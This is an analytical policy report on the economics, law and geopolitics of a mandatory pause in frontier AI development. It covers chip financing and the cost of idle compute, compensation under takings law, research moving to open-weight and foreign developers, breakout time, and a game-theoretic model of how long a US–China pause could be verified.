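| Bonds | The company borrows and owes interest however it uses the chips | Its shareholders, then bondholders if it defaults |
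| Purchase commitment | A developer promises a cloud company minimum payments | The developer, then the cloud company if the developer fails |
| Special-purpose company | A new company borrows to buy chips and leases them to a developer | The developer, then the new company's lenders and any guarantor |
| Supplier finance | A supplier lends to its own customer or takes shares | The customer's shareholders and the supplier |

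In Anthropic's largest recent deal, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the difference.

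Suppose Anthropic defaults with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion. Broadcom's guarantee tops up the sale proceeds to $36.25 billion, so Broadcom pays $16.25 billion. The lenders lose the remaining $13.75 billion unless they can recover it from Anthropic. A general pause would make this worse, because many owners might be trying to sell chips when developers needed fewer of them. Google designed the chips in this deal, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

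Anthropic can also borrow directly from Broadcom, by issuing it up to $42 billion of notes that can convert into shares, to cover lease payments. Google and Amazon offer a further $20 billion and $15 billion in financing, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The Broadcom notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. A long pause could therefore reduce Anthropic's income and make its debt more expensive at the same time.

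### The cost of a 90-day pause

Suppose a developer owns $40 billion of chips and writes them off evenly over five years, which comes to $8 billion of depreciation a year. If a pause idles 30% of the chips for 90 days, the wasted depreciation is:

$8 billion × 0.3 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.6 billion

The developer may also have borrowed to buy the chips. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5%. If the developer had borrowed the full price at that rate, interest on the idle chips would add $0.25 billion, bringing the total to about $0.84 billion.

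An order that stopped all research would idle much more than 30% of the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. No more than 27% went to serving paying customers, and the rest went to free access to Claude. If 66% of the chips sat idle, the 90-day cost in the example would be nearly $1.9 billion.

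To compare this with delayed revenue, suppose the developer sells $10 billion of services a quarter, and its sales would grow by 40% a quarter with new models but by 20% with only its existing ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for customer service delivery, partner fees and marketing, so the table counts 66% of the lost sales as a cost to the developer.

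| Length of pause | Idle chips (30%), with interest | Lost revenue | Lost revenue after those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 180 days | $1.7 billion | $7.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| One year | $3.4 billion | $35.0 billion | $23.1 billion |

The growth rates are invented, and the last row depends heavily on them. If rivals also had to stop, growth might fall only from 40% to 35% a quarter. A 90-day pause would then cost $0.5 billion in revenue, or about $0.3 billion after costs, which is less than the cost of the idle chips. The timing is also simplified, because a developer with finished models still to release would lose much of the revenue only after research had restarted.

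### Would customers use the idle chips?

If the order let developers use research chips to serve customers, they could avoid much of the waste. In the example, if half the idle chips earned just enough to cover their cost, the 90-day loss would fall from $0.84 billion to $0.42 billion. The work could also be profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing to serve paying customers.

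Anthropic appears to have enough customer demand to keep its research chips in use during a pause. According to its prospectus, customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave this spending as a main reason for its operating loss that quarter. During a pause, it could serve customers with its own research chips and let the expensive rentals expire.

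But a pause would free up a lot of chips. If Anthropic moved 30% of its computing from research to paying customers, the customers' share would rise from 27% to 57%. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If use of its models grew at the same rate, customers would need almost six months to fill the extra capacity, and they would take longer without new models. Other developers would also have spare chips, so prices would probably fall. When a developer stops renting chips, their owner has to find another customer or leave them idle.

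### Could a pause cause defaults?

The argument that a pause would cause serious financial damage is based on how closely the companies depend on one another. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in a $26 billion share sale planned alongside the IPO. If Anthropic got into trouble, the same companies could lose money on their shares, contracts and loans. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives.

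Suppliers' guarantees may not reduce total risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, quoted by UA.News, says they can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and make defaults more likely, because its costs are largely fixed and its revenue depends on use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

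Revenue from existing models could limit the cost of a pause, since it already covers much of developers' computing bills. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, almost twice its total computing bill. The company also made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, despite the June order against its newest models. That profit is only mild evidence that a developer could withstand a pause, because those models had just gone on sale and the order put little revenue at risk.

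A rough calculation suggests how long Anthropic could last if its revenue stopped growing altogether:

- At the third quarter's rate, revenue would be about $68 billion a year. Partner fees and marketing would take around 19%, leaving $55 billion for computing.
- Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, so it would be about $16 billion short.
- From then until the end of 2030, its obligations average about $117 billion a year, which would leave it short by about $62 billion a year.
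- It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September 2026. The IPO brought that to about $226 billion.

On these figures, Anthropic would have little money left by the end of 2030. Salaries and other costs would use it up sooner, but ending the SpaceXAI contract could save up to $37 billion a year over the rest of its term. Lenders might also lose confidence long before the cash ran out. A pause of a few months is very unlikely to bankrupt Anthropic by itself, but several years without growth could.

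Smaller companies would probably run into trouble first. Either side can end $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with Lambda if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time, and a bank might hesitate to finance a building during a pause. Anthropic could then cancel that part of the contract, but Lambda might already have ordered chips.

### How investors reacted in 2026

Market reactions to the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of how investors would react to a mandatory one. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, and neither did Anthropic's until 19 November. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its pretraining delay, but they had been trading for less than two weeks and the company had chosen the delay itself. They had risen 34% on their first day, when Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make new systems safe. The promise evidently did not alarm investors,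 although they may not have expected it to cost much.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a slowdown that overlapped with its summer restrictions on reinforcement learning. thezvi attributes the slowdown mostly to competition, since customers disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, falling behind a rival hurt Anthropic more than its own pauses did, and an order that stopped both companies at once would do less commercial damage than one that stopped only one of them.

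### Who might pay

Developers would probably struggle to win compensation from the government in court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If officials seized a company's chips for their own use, the government would clearly owe the company money. But when the government only restricts how an owner uses property, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the restriction. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978).

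Two other Supreme Court decisions favour the government. In 1942, the government ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could support the war effort. The Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that this was not a taking, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of halts longer than a year. A developer that could still use its chips to serve customers would have a weaker claim than the mine owners had.

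Developers would also struggle to argue that they had no reason to expect a pause. After the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have foreseen government intervention. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors about changing AI laws. It also acknowledges that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, Rijo reports. Government lawyers could use those warnings to argue that investors had accepted the risk.

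Contracts offer developers limited protection. Many commercial contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control, sometimes including government orders. But these clauses often don't excuse payment, and an order to stop research would not prevent Anthropic from paying Google. American courts can also excuse a party when an unforeseen event destroys the main purpose of a contract, but that argument would be weak if the developer could still use the chips to serve customers. Future contracts could, for example, suspend part of the rent during a pause or extend the lease by the length of the pause. Suppliers would probably charge more for taking on some of the risk.

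Congress could choose to pay compensation even if the Constitution did not require it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government grounded all commercial flights. Within two weeks, Congress gave airlines up to $5 billion in compensation and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Similar relief for idle chips would be affordable for a short pause. Scaling the earlier chip example up to $400 billion of chips gives a cost of about $8.4 billion for 90 days.

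The main objection to relief is that it would reward overbuilding. A developer that had committed to far more computing than it could afford would receive more than a cautious one. Companies that expected relief would have less reason to keep their contracts flexible, and each new commitment would make a future pause more expensive for the government.

Congress could reduce this problem by covering only obligations that companies took on before a fixed date, and by requiring them to offer idle chips to customers first. It could also lend the money, or take shares in return as it did with some airlines. Lenders have a weaker claim to relief than the airlines did, because the interest they charge already compensates them for the risk that a developer will default.

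## Would the research move to open-weight models and unpaused developers?

Some of the research would move. If a pause covered only the leading American developers, smaller American firms and foreign developers could carry on. The trained parameters of open-weight models are free to download, so anyone with a suitable server could also use one as a research agent. Researchers and investors could go abroad. Foreign developers with large computing clusters are the main concern, because they could eventually overtake leaders that had stopped. But they make some of their progress by copying the leaders, so overtaking them would probably take longer than the current gap suggests.

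### Rivals and start-ups at home

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic put off its next pretraining run and the general release of new frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post critical of Amodei's plans. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an outside index of coding agents.

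Anthropic's delay evidently did not make Google wait, but that doesn't mean any research moved from one company to the other, because Google must have started work on those models well before Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November. A one-day change in the two companies' market shares would also be weak evidence of that, because usage jumps whenever a popular model comes out.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. An order binding every large American developer would provide that assurance.

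A mandatory pause would not bind firms below its threshold. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and may have taken 11 times as much computing power to train, although that estimate is speculative.

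A start-up that knew the right methods could do a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in 90 days on about 1,900 H100s, which would cost less than $60 million to buy. It could hire researchers from the paused companies and raise money from their investors. The order could treat firms under common control as one company, but it would not cover an independent start-up unless the threshold were lower.

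### How far behind the followers are

The size of the gap depends on which developers are compared and what the test measures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Amodei puts the gap at six to twelve months. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said American laboratories are rarely further ahead than that, so his figure is closer to a maximum than an average.

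Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer's service. The two comparisons overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

| Comparison | Measure | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI's capabilities index | 3 months | October 2025 |
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI's capabilities index | 4 months | May 2026 |
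| Open and closed models | UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks only | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Chinese and American models | ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI | About 7 months | Average over time |
| Chinese and American models | Amodei's estimate | 6–12 months | November 2026 |

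The later figures are larger, but they come from narrower tests, so they do not show that the overall gap has grown.

The real lead may also be longer than these comparisons suggest, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally before releasing them, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead. Those internal models matter most here because a pause on AI-driven research would take them away from researchers.

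### Catching up with a frontier that has stopped

All these gaps were measured while the leaders were advancing. A follower that stays seven months behind is advancing as fast as the leader, partly by learning from the leader's latest models. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less to copy as it got closer, and would slow down.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They train on the answers of American models (distillation), buy practice tasks for less once they are no longer new, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead by about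 half.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for the time a follower needs to reach a leader that has halted. It assumes that the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while copying closes a fixed share of whatever remains:

T = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here L is the current lag in months, and u is the progress the follower makes by copying divided by the progress it makes through its own research. The table shows the formula's results for a follower six months behind.

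| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Half | 8 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

Nobody has measured that share directly. Gan's main example uses 81%, but this figure follows from the assumption that catching up takes 12 months, so it can't be evidence for it.

A strong follower could also catch up in less time than it was behind, because its computing power would keep growing and its own research agents would improve. In Gan's fuller model, a follower that had as much computing power as the leader and did not need to copy would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Chinese developers are far from having that much computing power.

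A pause limited to AI-driven research would slow the leaders without stopping them. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic would continue at about 62% of its current pace. In Gan's simple model, a follower can overtake the leader only if its own research, excluding what it copies, progresses faster than the leader's. With the leader at the 62% pace, a six-month lead would shrink towards about three months but no further if the follower made 80% of its progress by copying. A follower that made less than 38% of its progress by copying would eventually overtake the leader.

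A slowdown could make the world less safe even if the leading country keeps its lead. Gan tests a rule that requires developers to do their research with a model that is several months old, much like a long waiting period. The rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's AI from 75% to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country's AI rises from 80% to 87%, because the follower draws closer when both countries' systems are at their most dangerous. The probabilities are illustrative, but the mechanism is a serious objection to one country slowing down alone.

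### Open-weight models as research agents

Open-weight models are already good enough for much of the coding in AI research. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

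Coding and hacking tasks are difficult, but they have a clear test of success. An agent doing AI research also has to judge which experiments are worth running and whether a small gain will hold at larger scale. Results on coding and hacking are little evidence of how well an agent can make those judgments.

If open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, those available at the end of 2026 roughly match the closed models of late spring or summer that year. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by then. So a paused developer could recover much of the help it lost by running GLM 5.3 on its own chips, unless the order covered research agents based on any model, including other companies'.

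Individuals and small groups could run such agents too. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an older open-weight model, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, it fits on a server with eight H100s. Those chips could produce about 18,000 tokens a second at a tenth of their rated speed, enough for roughly 360 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The number would be lower if the agents kept long documents in memory, and the newest models may need several servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

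A second server could run the experiments, since eight H100s were enough for about half of the advances Barnett studied. But a small group could not check whether its ideas worked at full scale or turn its discoveries into a frontier model. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take 57 years on eight H100s at 40% of their rated speed, and one the size of GPT-5's would take about 650.

Open-weight users would therefore mostly contribute ideas, which during a pause would help the foreign developers who still had large clusters and permission to use them. Governments cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, but those models improve only if someone trains them further.

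### Staff and money going abroad

Researchers' past moves suggest that few would leave for China. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have too few chips for researchers to try their ideas freely. Qian concludes that any loss of researchers during a slowdown would be too small to change progress at the frontier.

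That evidence comes from years when American laboratories offered the highest pay, the most computing power and the chance to work at the frontier. A pause would take away much of the computing power and the frontier work. Researchers might also prefer a laboratory in Britain, Canada or the Gulf to one in China. A few dozen people who knew a leading company's unpublished methods could greatly help a foreign competitor.

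Investment could move abroad more quickly than researchers. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. If a pause made research clusters in the United States less profitable, investors could fund some of them elsewhere. New data centres take time to build and need chips that are already scarce, so a pause of a few months would probably affect where companies planned to build data centres more than where they did their research.

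### Dean Ball's questions

In March 2026, Dean Ball put five questions to people who want the United States and China to pause AI together. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces them:

1. What would have to happen before the pause could end, and who would decide?
2. Would the United States need capital controls to stop investors from funding chip factories, data centres or laboratories in other countries?
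3. Would it have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers?
4. How should supporters deal with the fact that autocratic governments commonly use such measures?
5. Would the agreement really have to be global?

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues say the halt must cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join, and would put pressure on the rest through sanctions, visa bans and controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

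Their draft would also prohibit funding banned research, which amounts to a capital control on one kind of project. American law already has a narrow version of this. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Extending such a rule to every country would be a large step, but ordinary foreign investment could continue.

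Revoking passports looks unnecessary for a similar reason. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. They can still travel to China, but they risk prosecution if they do that work without one. A pause could restrict research jobs abroad in the same way. Chip controls would also reduce the need to restrict researchers, because a researcher who moves to a country without large clusters can do little more than someone using open-weight models at home.

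Ball's concern about autocratic methods is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the current course is riskier. Officials could abuse a rule that lets them decide which foreign jobs a scientist may take, even if it didn't restrict passports. Scher and colleagues would end the pause only once researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, and would have a council led by the United States and China govern the agreement. This doesn't settle what happens if only one of the two countries thinks the problems are solved.

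### What it would cost to limit displacement

| Measure | Where it keeps research from moving | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Foreign developers | Lost sales for American chipmakers, and more reason for China to build its own chips |
| Checks on cloud customers | Foreign or covert users of rented chips | Paperwork and less privacy for ordinary customers |
| Blocking distillation | Foreign and open-weight developers | Less useful or less available products |
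| Low threshold | Domestic start-ups | Approvals for universities and ordinary companies |
| Matched foreign pause | Foreign developers | Intrusive inspections and a smaller American lead |

The figures that ChinaTalk cites give a rough estimate of the value of export controls. If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Letting Chinese developers double their computing power would therefore shorten the United States' lead by about three months. An order that halved American developers' computing power would shorten it by about the same amount.

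Export controls do not stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in another country. Cloud companies could check who their customers really are, and could limit the checks to those renting more than, say, 1,000 chips. This threshold would spare most businesses and still catch large training runs, but it would miss small experiments. Cloud companies in countries outside the scheme could also win customers by skipping these checks.

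Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals were closing the gap. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence suggests this and other safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But many of a coding agent's actions remain visible because they take place on the customer's computer, and resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Closing those routes could mean withholding the best coding models from many legitimate customers. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which a follower copies extends a 12-month catch-up to about 15 months.

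Developers could also hold back new models during the pause, which would give followers nothing new to copy. The developers would lose revenue, and customers would wait longer for better products.

A low threshold would bring start-ups under the order. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have stopped Kimi K2.5 as well as GPT-5. But the treaty's lower limits would subject many small runs and clusters to monitoring, so inspectors would spend much of their time on organisations that pose little risk.

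A matching pause abroad would address the largest risk directly, but it depends on each government being able to check the other, and Gan argues that such a pause becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows. Amodei wants to pursue cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls. The controls preserve the American lead if talks fail, though China may ask for their removal in exchange for an agreement.

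Without an agreement, a government would have to decide how large a lead it needs before pausing. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first how large it should be, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the risk of displacement will always be an argument against pausing. The government could avoid this by setting a minimum lead in advance, such as six months on an agreed test that includes unreleased models, and reviewing the order if the lead fell below it.

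## How long could a pause last?

Proposed pauses range from six months to several decades. If developers kept buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, it would become harder to sustain over time. The first training run afterwards would bring a bigger jump in capability, and a secret project would need less time to produce a dangerous model. A pause of several years would therefore have to restrict more than training runs.

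### From six months to decades

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and for governments to speed up work on new regulators and on tracking large computing clusters. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other AI research and existing products could continue. Six months might be enough for companies to agree on how to test their models, but it is very little time to set up a regulator, given that the pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years.

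Amodei's "extra year or two" is the delay he hopes to gain for alignment work and for public debate about how society should use AI. A pause on AI-driven research alone would have to last much longer than the delay it produced. If progress continued at 62% of its current pace, as METR's estimates imply for Anthropic, each year of the pause would delay progress by about four and a half months. A one-year delay would require a pause of more than two and a half years, or somewhat less if agents would otherwise have sped up research even more.

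The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. An interview about the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the extra decade as time to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible. Life would still change quickly, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

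The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it later. They also expect governments to need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

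The necessary length of a pause depends heavily on how productive safety research is. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), describes a scenario in which safety research has to make the most advanced model about 57 times less dangerous to meet a monthly limit on catastrophic risk. If a laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, and each halving of the risk took 2.9 months, this would take about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months. Nobody has measured this productivity, so any proposed length is partly a guess.

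### Progress that builds up during a pause

A halt on training stops developers from putting their progress into a new model, but they can continue to buy chips and look for better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of leading AI clusters grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. If that continues alongside the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated, the first run after a halt of *t* years can be more effective than a run of the same duration at the start by a factor of:

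(2.5 × 3)ᵗ

After 12 months, the factor is 7.5. The table shows how the factor changes if the order also freezes algorithmic research or cluster growth.

| What the order freezes | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 2.7 | 7.5 | 56 |
| Training and cluster growth | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| Training and algorithmic research | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The threefold estimate comes from before agents did much of the research, so it may be too low for a pause that leaves them running. If agents raised it to sixfold, a year's halt on training would allow a run 15 times as effective. The last row is also an ideal case, since some research would continue abroad, in exempt safety projects or in secret. Developers can't save unused chip time, but they can use the chips to produce practice tasks and training data for the next model.

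Without a pause, developers could have done the same training run on the same date, after releasing several smaller improvements, so the build-up would not put them further ahead. A year-long halt would combine those improvements into one model, so people would have less chance to find problems while they were small.

Freezing cluster growth would reduce the jump, but it would also limit the computing power available to customers. A freeze on research would avoid that limit but would be much harder for a government to verify.

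### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

In 2023 Nora Belrose, then an interpretability researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She considered gradual progress safer because developers can correct each model's faults, then use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. If hardware kept improving during a pause, lifting the pause all at once would cause a jump in capability. She thought governments were unlikely to manage a careful phase-out, and that even during a gradual phase-out, the hardware available for training would improve faster than without a pause.

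Belrose assumed that chip performance at a given price doubles every 2.5 years, which makes chips 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty. At that rate, chips would improve by only about 32% during a one-year pause. Clusters have grown much faster because companies have also spent more on chips each year. Her objection to a short pause is therefore strongest if companies keep expanding their clusters during the pause.

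She also expected alignment research to stagnate if researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. In her view, the mostly theoretical work done before GPT-3 had achieved very little. She predicted that development would move underground and to countries with looser rules, and that political pressure to end the pause would grow as those countries caught up. She thought that a worldwide pause was unlikely and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

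Amodei thinks that current models, unlike those of 2023, give researchers plenty to study. This is a good defense of a pause of a year or two, but a weaker defense of one lasting decades, because some failures may appear only in models that nobody has built yet.

The build-up could also help safety research. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power quadruples each year and that it normally uses half of it to improve capabilities. After a 12-month pause, the laboratory could follow its original path at its original speed with an eighth of its computing power. It could then spend on safety the three eighths that it would normally have used for capabilities, and each model would arrive a year late with no sudden jump. But a rule would have to hold the laboratory to that eighth, because the laboratory would have a strong commercial reason to use all its computing power to catch up.

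Scher and colleagues propose restricting algorithmic research as well as training, which would avoid part of the build-up. They also argue that going without a halt risks tyranny, because between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence.

Belrose's preference for gradual progress partly supports a pause on AI-driven research, since agents that speed up research could cause the sudden jump she fears. But developers could still cause a jump if they saved up human-made improvements during the pause.

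### Breakout time

Breakout time is the interval between breaking an agreement and achieving a dangerous result. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. During that year, other governments would have to notice a violation, agree on what had happened and respond. If these steps together take longer than the breakout time, even reliable monitoring won't prevent the dangerous result.

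For AI, breakout time depends on how close the permitted models are to dangerous ones, how many chips a violator has and how efficiently it can use them. The build-up therefore shortens breakout time. Suppose that at the start of a pause, a secret training run would take 90 days on a tenth of a cluster. If the cluster became 2.5 times as powerful over the next year, the same run would take 36 days on a tenth of it, or 12 days if algorithms also became three times as efficient. An inspector who checked the cluster every 30 days would have three chances to catch the 90-day run but could miss the 12-day run completely.

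Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout could be quick under their treaty because it lets countries keep their chips. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve. The draft treaty relies on fast inspections instead. A country has five days to explain suspicious activity, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the treaty's council calls for an inspection. But the council can call for one only by consensus, and the United States and China would both be members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

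### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long two rival countries could sustain a voluntary pause. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month by copying the leader. The follower also does its own research, at a speed that rises with the square root of its computing power. Computing power doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every year.

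During the pause, both countries stop improving capabilities but continue safety research. The capability gap between them stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own research. This window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later.

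Gan gives each country a value for each outcome:

- 3.2 for an advance that the rival does not answer in time
- 2.5 for a pause that both countries obey
- 1.0 for a race
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances

If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, its rival restarts and the two countries race. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth more than waiting. A 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of complying. As the window shrinks, it takes more monitoring to keep the chance at 32%. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. Cooperation is possible only if:

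ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ k

Here B is the value of an unanswered advance, C is the value of cooperation, R is the value of a race, w is the window in months, and k is the cost of monitoring intense enough to detect cheating once a month on average. The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most a country will pay for. If k is 27, the window has to be at least 6.9 months.

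| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer agree to continue. Gan also changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
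|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified safety research that matches in both countries | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could also cheat, and its rival's window shrinks too | 12.4 |

Matched safety research extends the agreement because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. The figures of 25.5 and 31.8 months come from separate changes, so neither shows the combined effect of matched research and cheaper monitoring. This part of the model stops applying at month 31.8, because a follower that started cheating then could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

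Most of the safety benefit comes from the first 12 months of a mutual pause. The chance of a catastrophe caused by either country's AI falls from 80% in a race to 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures apply only if the danger ends as soon as one country completes its development. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country also finishes, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%.

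Gan's paper is a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all of its output. The calibration is illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. Several numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe without a slowdown, and the values that countries place on each outcome are invented. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those from the simulation, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

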